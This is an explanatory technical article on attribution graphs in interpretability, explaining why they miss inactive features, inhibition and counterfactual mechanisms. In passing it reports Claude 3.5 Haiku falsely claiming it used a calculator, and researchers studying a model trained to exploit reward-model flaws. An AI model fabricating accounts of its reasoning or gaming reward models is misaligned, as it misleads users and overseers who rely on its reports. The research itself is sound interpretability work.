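# Inactive features, inhibition and counterfactual mechanisms missing from attribution graphs

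## What an attribution graph records

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce one token (a word or part of a word) on one prompt. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the graphs in roughly their present form in March 2025. The graphs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms people can understand.

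In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, which sport Michael Jordan plays, and requested a one-word answer. The model replied "Basketball". When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definite record of such a sports figure. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote such an apology, and they were inactive or only weakly active on the Jordan prompt. An attribution graph of the "Basketball" reply can show what promoted that answer, but by default it doesn't show why the model didn't apologise for not knowing.

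### Features and the cross-layer transcoder

A transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token of the prompt. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use large banks of neurons to process information within each position.

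Explaining a model neuron by neuron is difficult because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. So researchers train a second, much wider network to imitate the MLP layers, and penalise it for using many of its units at once. These units are the features. A feature is zero on most tokens and, when it is active, usually corresponds to something recognisable, such as the word "digital", a basketball discussion or an upcoming rhyme. People label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and at the output tokens it makes more likely.

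A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP layer by predicting its outputs from its inputs. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used one per layer to trace circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The Anthropic method generally uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues preferred this design in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) because it shortens the explanations. For one of their prompts about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features passing the same information along, and the CLT collapsed the chain into features at layer 1.

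In symbols, let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for one token position. The activations of the features at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{enc}^{\ell}\right)$$

and the CLT's imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ is one feature's encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream to which that feature responds. The feature writes its decoder vectors, which are in the matrices $W_{dec}$. Ameisen and colleagues leave the constant encoder bias, $b_{enc}$, out of their formula. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) include both it and a decoder bias in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs.

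The quantity inside the brackets is the feature's pre-activation, $h$. JumpReLU sets the feature's activation to $h$ if $h$ is above a threshold $\theta$, and to zero otherwise. (The ordinary ReLU function, which some transcoders use instead, is the case $\theta = 0$.) With a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.51 gives an activation of 0.51, but a pre-activation of 0.49 gives zero. A feature that just missed its threshold therefore has the same activation as one that was far below it.

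Very few features exceed the threshold at any one time. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features across all layers, of which about 88 were active on an average token. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million and 235. In both cases, fewer than one feature in a hundred thousand was active, which is why a person can hope to read the resulting graph.

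### The local replacement model

A CLT can replace the MLP layers of the original model. When the 18-layer model ran with its largest CLT in place of the MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on a varied set of text snippets chosen so that the next token was not too obvious. The CLT's small errors at one layer feed into the next and accumulate.

Matching the original model half the time isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so the method adds a correction for each prompt. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's approximation at every layer and token position. They add that difference back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns (which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the denominators used to normalise the model's vectors at their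 values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's outputs exactly, but only on this prompt, since a different prompt would need different constants.

Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation removes the main nonlinearities in a transformer outside the MLPs, and the CLT has already replaced the MLPs. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold on each feature, so the effect of one feature's activation on the next feature's pre-activation is linear, involving only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models (generative models that refine their output over many steps), states that the interactions between features are linear on the assumption that the set of active features stays fixed.

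### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model at work. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | A token of the prompt, as the model first encodes it | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of an MLP output that the CLT failed to reproduce | No | Yes |
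| Output logit | The model's score for one candidate next token | Yes | No |

Every version of the method limits feature nodes to "active" features, as in the second row. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces a model that takes both images and text, defines its feature nodes as active features at a particular layer and position. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, which much outside work relies on, computes the effects of each "non-zero" feature.

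Edges carry numbers. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the weight of the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between the two in the local replacement model. The connection strength comes from following everything the source writes, by every linear route, to the place where the target reads:

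$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,\,t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and the target. The matrix $J$ describes how a vector changes between two places in the frozen model. The vector may stay at the same token position in the residual stream, where only normalisation changes it, or attention heads may move it to a later position and transform it. The formula then compares the resulting vector with the target's encoder vector. The edge is positive if they point in similar directions, meaning the source excites the target, and negative if they point in opposite directions, meaning the source inhibits it.

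Edges from token embeddings and error nodes work in the same way, with the embedding or error vector in place of activation times decoder. And because all the routes are linear, the contributions simply add up. The pre-activation of a target feature is the sum of its incoming edges, plus its encoder bias if it has one:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} + b_t$$

(Ameisen and colleagues print the sum with $w_{s \to t}$ alone under it, but their text describes a sum of edges, so the factor $a_s$ belongs there. Any constants on the decoder side need a place in the sum too; Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give them nodes of their own.)

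Suppose a basketball feature at the last token has a bias of −0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, and receives +0.9 from a Michael Jordan feature, +0.3 from a feature for the word "sport" and −0.2 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 0.9, which is above the threshold, so it fires at 0.9 and becomes a source whose outgoing edges are all proportional to that value. If the Michael Jordan feature had been half as active, its edge would have been 0.45. The basketball feature's pre-activation would also have been 0.45, and it would not have fired.

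Real graphs have the same structure. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path in the graph starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through features that promote naming a sport, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. A second path starts from the name and runs through basketball-related features, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative ones to "football". Some features, including the Michael Jordan ones, also have edges straight to the output that run only through attention. The graph gives a satisfying account of where "basketball" came from, and everything in it was active on this prompt.

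### Frozen attention, error nodes and pruning

Because attention is frozen, the graph includes the information that moved between token positions but not why the model moved it from those positions rather than others. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain the attention patterns.

Error nodes hold whatever the CLT missed, so they have effects but no causes and no readable meaning. The errors are not negligible. Normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku's. A common measure of a graph is the replacement score, which is roughly the share of influence from prompt to output that passes through features and avoids error nodes altogether. On the 18-layer model's graph for a phrase from a patent document, the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37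 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. Ordinary neurons have no imitation error if all of them are kept, and some researchers have gone back to them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from neurons and compares them with two families of transcoders at a practical level of sparsity, between 10 and 100 active units. Only one of the two families scored higher than the neurons.

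Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, because even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. On Haiku, with 235 active features per token, a twenty-token prompt would have about 4,700 feature nodes. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and adds up the strength of all the paths from each node to the output. It then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence and, among those, the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of five hundred. For a prompt about an invented acronym, it left 55 nodes, while lighter pruning left 236. Researchers then sort the remaining nodes by hand into groups with related meanings, and most published diagrams show these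 groups.

### Ablation and steering

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may produce the same output through different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model and observing the effects. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, while steering sets it to another chosen value, often well outside its normal range. In both cases, the experimenter computes how the change would alter the feature's output, adds the difference to the MLP output, and runs the rest of the model.

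An attribution graph predicts the effects of interventions on the model. If the graph has two parallel paths, as in the basketball example, interfering with one should change the output and leave the other path mostly unaffected, and Ameisen and colleagues found that it did. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence that the graph assigned. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change what the model writes, though, and they frequently had to use negative multiples of the features' original values. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so removing them leaves some of it intact.

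If the experimenter keeps attention frozen and changes feature A, the effect on a feature B directly downstream is almost certain to agree with the graph, because the edge from A to B was computed from the same fixed weights. The test is more informative at the next step, where the change in B should change C, which should in turn change the output.

Steering can also activate a feature that was inactive on the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they turned these down and switched on California features, found with a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

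Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used both tools on the open Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the noun. In the graph for the largest model they traced, accountant features were already active at "is". Hanna and Ameisen ablated features of this sort where models had chosen the correct article, and steered them to five times their usual activation where models had chosen the wrong one. In cases that called for "an", ablation made "an" less likely and steering made it considerably more likely. Both interventions had little effect in cases that called for "a", which is much the more common article. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen active features. Ablating those occasionally did harm, and steering them did not help.

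## Why an inactive feature leaves no trace

The weight of an edge is $a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, and an inactive feature has $a_s = 0$, so every edge out of an inactive feature has weight zero, however large $w_{s \to t}$ is. An inactive feature that would have made an apology almost certain if it had fired therefore contributes nothing to the output, just like an inactive feature unrelated to apologies.

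That alone wouldn't hide the feature completely. Other features still raise and lower its pre-activation, which has a definite value on every prompt. But the algorithm never calculates how much each input contributes to that value. To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues run one backward pass (a calculation that works back from a target to everything that fed into it) for each output logit and active feature. Inactive features aren't targets, so they get no nodes, and the graph can't show the negative inputs that kept them inactive.

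Leaving out inactive features saves computation. With Haiku's largest CLT, a twenty-token prompt has 600 million possible feature nodes, one for each feature at each token position, but only about 4,700 are active. The computation needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features, and *circuit-tracer* limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default.

The features that inhibit an inactive feature are usually missing from the pruned graph too. Suppose a feature for famous athletes is active, and its only effect on this prompt is to keep another feature below its threshold. It has a node in the full graph, but that node has no outgoing edges, so its influence on the output is zero and pruning removes it. If the feature also promotes the answer, it stays in the pruned graph, but the graph shows only that effect.

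### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and no bias, and each unit of its activation adds 0.5 to the score of an apology. The feature receives positive input from "Assistant" features, which are active whenever the model replies to a user.

| | Known name | Unknown name |
|---|---|---|
| Input from "Assistant" features | +4 | +4 |
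| Input from "known answer" features | −6 | 0 |
| Input from "unknown name" features | 0 | +2 |
| Pre-activation | −2 | 6 |
| Activation | 0 | 6 |
| Amount added to the apology's score | 0 | 3 |

In the graph for the unknown name, the "can't answer" feature has a node, with edges of +4 and +2 coming in and an edge of +3 going out to the apology.

The graph for the known name shows none of this, not even the −6, which is the largest number in the table by magnitude and the reason the model doesn't apologise. The graph also doesn't show how close the feature came to firing. The input from the "known answer" features would only have to weaken from −6 to −2.9 for the pre-activation to reach 1.1 and the feature to fire.

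Even the unknown name's graph is incomplete, because it has no nodes for the "known answer" features, which were inactive. The apology depended on their being inactive. If they had been active, the "can't answer" feature's pre-activation would have been 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, and that feature would have been inactive.

Haiku has a real circuit of roughly this shape, with groups of features in place of the single feature here.

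### What pruning does to negative edges

Inhibition that weakens a feature without silencing it does appear in the graph. The target is still active, so it has a node, and the inhibitor has a negative edge to it. The basketball features' negative edges to "football" are also visible, since output logits always have nodes.

The pruning pseudocode published by Ameisen and colleagues handles negative edges crudely, dropping their minus signs before calculating each source's share of a node's input. They mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative.

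On a third invented prompt, the model partly recognises a name, and the "can't answer" feature receives inputs of +4, +2 and −1, giving it an activation of 5. If shares are computed from absolute values, the three sources get 57%, 29% and 14%, so the inhibitor is counted as a minor contributor, as if it supported the feature. If negative inputs are clamped to zero, the shares are 67%, 33% and 0%, and pruning removes the inhibitor if it has no other route to the output.

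Absolute values are better for studying inhibition because the inhibitor may stay in the graph, where a person can look up the sign of its original edge. They don't help with the known name, because an inhibitor that completely suppresses its target has no edge for pruning to keep. More effective suppression therefore leaves less to see in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues mention in passing that attribution in general doesn't handle inhibition well.

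### Is anything really missing?

This matters only if inactive features are part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes only active features are involved in the mechanism behind a response, and that this assumption can be false. The assumption has remained in the method, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the graph as one of active features and their interactions.

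One reasonable defence of the assumption is that the active features, token embeddings, error nodes and fixed biases already add up exactly to the score of every output token. An inactive feature writes a vector of zeros to the residual stream, so deleting all 600 million or so inactive nodes for the twenty-token prompt and rerunning the local replacement model would give exactly the same output. On this view, including them seems to add nothing to an explanation.

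A complete list of contributions to an output doesn't include everything the output depended on. The payments into and out of a bank account add up to its balance, but the owner can't learn from a list of them why a bill that usually comes in March didn't come.

Setting the "known answer" features to zero raises the apology's score, even though the graph for the known name has no path from those features to the apology and so predicts no change. Without them, the "can't answer" feature has a pre-activation of 4, so it fires and adds 2 to the score. The local replacement model would show this change because it still contains the inactive features and their thresholds, which the graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues note that the model may respond to a disturbance by activating features that were off before.

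Gradients don't reveal the dependence either. A feature's activation is zero everywhere below its threshold, so a small change to its inputs doesn't affect it. The slope is zero at −2 and would also be zero at 0.99, so a method that measures only slopes will find no dependence in either case.

The rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and the effects of ablation in the original model is good evidence about active features, but the test could not measure changes in downstream features that started at zero. The researchers measured each change as a fraction of the feature's original activation, which is undefined when that activation is zero. They do mention that initially inactive components could switch on and compensate for an ablation, which is one reason it might not have the predicted effect.

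In a review of circuits research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms, because a graph of 57 + 39 doesn't show how the model adds numbers in general. The comparison also fits inactive features. A trace of a computer program lists the lines that ran. If the program checked for an error, found none and skipped the warning message, the warning isn't in the trace, although a programmer who reads the source code can see both the warning and the condition for printing it.

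So the defence is correct about what produced the output, but it doesn't explain why the model did this and not something else. The active features may be enough to explain why the model said "basketball", but they aren't enough to explain why it didn't say that it didn't know.

### Adding an inactive feature by hand

A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can easily fill this gap. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions, and the threshold applies only after that sum is computed. The researcher can therefore run one more backward pass from the inactive feature's encoder vector and get the exact contribution of every source. For the known name, the "Assistant" features contribute +4 and the "known answer" features contribute −6. The "known answer" features have their own nodes, so the researcher can then trace what activated them.

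In *DifFRACT*, a paper on image generators, each graph starts from a chosen feature rather than an output. The graph breaks down the feature's pre-activation instead of its activation, partly because the pre-activation "remains informative even when the feature is inactive". The breakdown leaves out constant terms, such as biases, and combines them into a single number. That number is worth checking when a feature is inactive, because a large negative bias can keep the feature off without any inhibitor.

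The added node has incoming edges, but its outgoing edges are still zero because its activation is zero. It therefore has no influence on the output, and ordinary pruning would delete it unless the researcher exempts it or treats it as an extra output. The graph also still doesn't show what the feature would have done if it had been active. To calculate that, the researcher has to choose a hypothetical activation and multiply it by the connection strength. For example, at an activation of 4, the "can't answer" feature would have added 2 to the apology.

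Even the 4 is a simplification, because it assumes that removing the "known answer" features changes nothing else. In a real model, they would also affect other features that feed into "can't answer". The breakdown is exact for the original prompt, but it gives only a first estimate of what would happen if the "known answer" features were inactive. Testing that estimate requires intervening on the model.

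Ameisen and colleagues say that they can include an inactive feature in this way when they have a hypothesis about which one matters, but that doing so detracts from one of the method's main benefits, exploration without a hypothesis. With an ordinary graph, a researcher enters a prompt and may find a mechanism that nobody had thought of. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues gives this as the reason for having such methods, since the mechanisms in language models are often difficult to guess in advance. A researcher who picks a feature by hand can only test a guess, and someone who has never thought of a "can't answer" feature won't add one.

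The scale of the search is another obstacle. For its case studies, *DifFRACT* examined roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, each of which took up to 1,000 backward passes and about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Even 2,000 features are a tiny fraction of those inactive in a large CLT, so Ameisen and colleagues want an automatic way to find the inactive features that matter.

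### What the open tools support

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release of tools that let users trace circuits, annotate and share attribution graphs, and change feature values to see how the output responds. It says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps.

The third of these works for silent features. With *circuit-tracer*, a user can set any feature at any layer and token position to any value, without making a graph first. The library's paper gives a one-line example that sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. A user who suspects a "can't answer" feature can switch it on and check whether the output contains an apology.

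Tracing what kept a feature inactive is harder. By default, the library starts from the most likely next tokens, up to ten, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. It also accepts functions of the outputs, such as the difference between two tokens' scores, and the documentation for version 0.5.0 also lists "specific logits or directions" as custom targets. Neither the paper nor that documentation describes a way to give an inactive feature a node, so a user will probably need to write some code.

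Work on a related problem suggests that the code needn't be complicated. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) start their graphs from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's internal activations. The probe's score is $\bar{\theta}^{T} x^{\ell}$, where $\bar{\theta}$ is the probe's direction and $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream. A feature's pre-activation has the same form, with the encoder vector in place of $\bar{\theta}$ and a bias added, so the same procedure should work for an inactive feature, although their experiments are about probes.

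Those experiments also show how much a graph depends on its starting point. In an example from Palit and colleagues, a report quotes a toxic message and the model continues the report with the harmless word "removed". A graph of that word needn't include the features that detected the toxicity. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they built one graph from a toxicity probe and one from the output for each prompt, then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two. Removing the features found only in the probe graph cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the output graph changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for a truthfulness probe, where removing the features found only in the probe graph changed the token in 25% of cases. Still,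 a graph that starts from the output can omit active features that strongly affect something else inside the model.

### Would raw neurons avoid the problem?

Features are inactive so often because training makes them sparse. The *circuit-tracer* paper points out that a model's own neurons, by contrast, are often non-zero, which makes it difficult to say when one is firing. If neurons are never exactly zero, perhaps an attribution graph built from them would not need to leave any out.

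Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that small sets of neurons could account for the model's behaviour about as well as small sets of learned features. In one task, the model had to make a verb agree with its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"), and about 200 neurons accounted for its behaviour almost perfectly.

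The neurons in this model use the SiLU activation function, which multiplies the input $x$ by a gate $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues freeze the gate at its value on the prompt because this makes everything else linear, which is also why others freeze attention.

Suppose the invented "can't answer" feature were a neuron of this type. (Llama's neurons also multiply the result by a second input, which doesn't affect the argument.) On the known name, its input is still −2 and the gate is 12% open, so its activation is about −0.24 instead of zero. The neuron can have a node, with an edge from the "known answer" input, but the nearly closed gate shrinks that edge from −6 to −0.72. The resulting effect on the apology's score is −0.36. Removing the "known answer" input would open the gate and raise that score by about 2.1, so the graph shows roughly a sixth of the true effect.

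Stronger suppression makes the graph less accurate. If the "known answer" input were −12, the neuron's input would be −8 and the gate would be almost completely shut. The edge traced through the neuron to the apology would be about −0.002, even though removing the input would still raise the apology's score by about 2. Pruning by size would remove this edge. Using raw neurons therefore only replaces an exact zero with a small number that is of little use.

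In some neuron-based graphs, inactive neurons leave no trace either. As a baseline for their CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a certain activation to zero and considered only the rest, which gives neurons a threshold like that of features.

What does make a difference is the baseline to which a method compares each activation. Arora and colleagues use two versions of their score for a neuron $v$. With a single prompt $x$, they multiply the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output measure $m$, which is how much $m$ changes for each unit of activation:

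$$v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

With a second, contrasting prompt $x'$, they replace the activation with the difference between the two prompts:

$$\left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

For the original "can't answer" feature, $x$ is the known name, $x'$ is the unknown name and $m$ is the apology's score. The first formula gives 0 × 0.5 = 0. The second gives (0 − 6) × 0.5 = −3, so the feature's inactivity now helps explain the apology's low score. The same formulas work for more than neurons, and Arora and colleagues apply them to learned features. For inactive units, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice between features and neurons.

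Arora and colleagues turned to the single-prompt version because real text doesn't come in matched pairs, and researchers may have no hypothesis from which to construct one. This version compares each unit's activation with zero, so it assigns no effect to a unit that is already at zero.

They check a circuit by running the model with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average over a dataset. This can also reveal that a feature's inactivity mattered. If half the names in the dataset are known and half unknown, the "can't answer" feature has an average activation of 3. When a proposed circuit for the known name leaves this feature out, the test therefore switches it on, which adds 1.5 to the apology's score and makes the circuit match the full model less closely. If the test set the omitted neurons to zero instead, the feature would stay off, and leaving it out would not affect the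 match.

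## Kinds of absence: suppressed, undriven, overridden or merely unseen

An attribution graph can omit a step that the model carried out, so a gap in the graph doesn't by itself show that a feature was inactive. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem when they gave Haiku questions involving the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one reply, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation and suggested that the model was guessing, but the researchers didn't rule out a calculation that their method couldn't show. For example, the model might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

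When a similar question needed the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64. The method can pick up some arithmetic, which makes it more likely that the model guessed the cosine. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a calculation's absence from the graph is fairly weak evidence that the model didn't do it.

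### Active in the model, missing from the graph

Pruning is the easiest cause to check, because a researcher can keep more nodes and look again. A mechanism inside an error node is harder to recover. Ameisen and colleagues describe how Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters and capitals, for password-stealing malware. Its refusal features were active, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

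A mechanism can also be active but missing from the graph because it runs through attention, which the graph treats as fixed. Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues then searched by hand and found three features that were active on the correct option, which interventions confirmed were crucial. These features probably worked by directing attention to that option.

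The graph for the cosine question had a similar gap when the user suggested that the final answer was 4. It showed the model working backwards from this hint to a cosine of 0.8, which the model was going to multiply by 5. The graph did not show why the model used the hint, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute this gap to the frozen attention patterns.

Sometimes the CLT has no feature for the concept in question. In about half of the poems Lindsey and colleagues examined, Haiku activated features for possible rhyme words before it started the second line of a rhyming couplet. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have lacked features for the words the model planned. CLTs trained only on pretraining text (the general text from which a model first learns) had very few refusal features, so a researcher using one could wrongly conclude that the model has no refusal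 mechanism.

Even when a CLT has a feature for a concept, the model may represent that concept while the feature's activation is zero. One reason is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature for American cities may be inactive on "New York" and "Los Angeles" because other features cover those two. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Someone who saw a "say 'during'" feature active on one prompt and inactive on the next might look for whatever had suppressed it, when a near-duplicate was active in its place.

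### Suppressed and undriven features

If a feature really is inactive and no other feature has taken its place, its inputs show why. Let $P$ be the sum of its positive inputs on the prompt, $N$ the total size of its negative inputs, and $b$ its bias. Its pre-activation is

$$h = P - N + b$$

and this is no higher than the threshold $\theta$. The feature is suppressed if $P + b > \theta$, because it would fire if the negative inputs went away. It is undriven if $P + b \leq \theta$, because it would stay silent even then.

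In the invented example of the known name, the "can't answer" feature has $P = 4$, $N = 6$, no bias and a threshold of 1, so it is suppressed. The California features on the prompt about Dallas were presumably undriven, since nothing in that prompt pointed to California. A feature can also have too little positive input and be inhibited at the same time. With $P = 0.5$ and $N = 6$, the "can't answer" feature would count as undriven, and removing its inhibitors wouldn't make it fire. Supplying the missing input might not make it fire either, because the inhibitors would still be active.

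Steering a feature doesn't show whether it was suppressed or undriven. Steering sets the activation directly and bypasses the feature's inputs, so an experimenter can switch on either kind and see the same effect on the output. This shows what the feature would do if it fired, but the experimenter has to change its inputs to find out why it didn't.

In a real model, thousands of sources feed into each feature, so the definition of a suppressed feature can also include features whose inputs are just noise that cancels out. Suppose 2,000 sources add 0.005 each and another 2,000 subtract 0.005 each. Then $P = 10$ and $N = 10$, and a feature with a threshold of 1 counts as suppressed, although removing any one source would change its pre-activation by only 0.005. Calling a feature suppressed is useful only if removing a small group of sources, preferably with a recognisable meaning, would let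 it fire.

### Default pathways

Some suppressed features, such as the "can't answer" feature, get their positive input from something very general, like the fact that the model is replying to a user. They belong to default pathways, which are active throughout a class of contexts unless something inhibits them.

Lindsey and colleagues found a particularly clear case of a feature that was active by default. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models (the models that score answers during training). The feature, which represented the idea of these flaws, was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same texts without the conversational format. Features for the format fed directly into this feature. Finding it active in a conversation would therefore reveal little about that conversation,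 and finding it inactive would be much more surprising.

A positive encoder bias could also make a feature active by default. For example, a feature with a bias of 2 and a threshold of 1 fires without any input. This is probably uncommon in a CLT, because such a feature would be active on every token where nothing inhibited it, and training penalises activity. Such a case would be easy to misread because the bias isn't one of the graph's four node types. A researcher who added the inactive feature by hand would see its inhibitors but not the bias they counteract.

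A default can also be overridden while its features stay active. Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for adding 4 and 5 still push towards "9" by default, but they also feed into features that use the 9 as an intermediate result, because features for the type of expression indicate that there is another step. The graph therefore contains the default, what it promoted and what overrode it. It would contain none of these if the expression features had switched the default off.

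### Disinhibition

Sometimes the important inactive feature is an inhibitor. In disinhibition, feature A allows feature C to fire by silencing feature B, which would otherwise have silenced C.

In an extension of the invented example, a user asks for an obscure detail about a famous athlete. The name sends +6 to a "known answer" feature, but a feature for obscure details sends it −8, so the "known answer" feature stays inactive. If active, it would have sent −6 to the "can't answer" feature. Without that inhibition, the "can't answer" feature receives +4 from the "Assistant" features, fires, and promotes an apology. The graph shows a path from "Assistant" to "can't answer" to the apology, which is a poor explanation because the "Assistant" features are active on every question. The "can't answer" feature fired on this one because the feature for obscure details suppressed "known answer",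 but the feature for obscure details has no edge to anything on that path.

Lindsey and colleagues found a partial version of this in Haiku. When the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, features for English quotation marks act mainly by inhibiting features that would make "large" less likely in English. Their direct effect on the features that promote "large" is weak and mixed. The strongest negative edge from one of these quotation-mark features goes to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages, such as French, and makes it less likely in other languages, especially English. The researchers take this as a sign that English is the model's default output language. They could see this inhibition only because the inhibited feature was still active.

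The table shows how an inactive feature should respond to three kinds of change, assuming that each change leaves everything else as it was.

| Why the feature is inactive | Remove its inhibitor | Add positive input | Change the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Fires | Fires if the input outweighs the inhibitor | Fires where its specific input is present and the inhibitor is absent |
| Suppressed, on a default pathway | Fires | Fires if the input outweighs the inhibitor | Fires on almost any prompt of the same class without the inhibitor |
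| Undriven | Has no inhibitor, or stays silent without it | Fires, unless an inhibitor is also present | Fires only where the new prompt supplies the missing input |
| An inhibitor that is itself suppressed | Fires, and weakens or silences its own target | Fires if the input outweighs its inhibitor | Fires where its own inhibitor is absent, if something still drives it |

The assumption rarely holds exactly. Changing the prompt is the least precise test because a new name or question alters hundreds of features at once. It can show that a feature is able to fire, but not which change made it fire.

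### Inhibition that graphs do show

Apart from edges to candidate outputs, such as "football", the negative edges in a graph come from inhibition too weak to silence its target. Ameisen and colleagues compared the fixed connections between features with how often the features were active together over about 150 million tokens. Large negative connections in particular were often unused. This didn't surprise them, since an active inhibitor with such a connection may guarantee that its target never fires.

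Some visible inhibition works against the answer that the model gives. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in Haiku's late layers that fire just before a certain word and make that word less likely. One discourages "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word. Another discourages "rabbit" but promotes the fragments "ra" and "bit". The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure of the exact role, or why the features are so common and prominent only in late layers. Because the features make the likely word less likely without promoting any particular alternative, apart from the odd fragment, they don't represent a rival answer that the model nearly gave.

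The graphs in *DifFRACT* break down pre-activations, so they can show what inhibited a silent target if the edge is large enough. Some inhibition is still lost when the method shrinks the graph. An image has 1,024 positions in this set-up, and the graph for an image feature starts with a median of 10,356 nodes. The method cuts this to about 1,000 by summing each feature's contributions over all positions. A source that contributes +3 in one part of the image and −3 in another then totals zero, and *DifFRACT* acknowledges that summing can hide such cancellations.

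*DifFRACT* also tested whether its graphs identify useful features to change. One target was a kind of default called the colour prior, an image generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. The experimenters scaled features up or down, or reversed their sign, and generated each image again from the same random seed. Annotators compared the two images without knowing what had been done to them. Five of the ten blind experiments had only one annotator each. The other five had three, whose agreement was between 0.71 and 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

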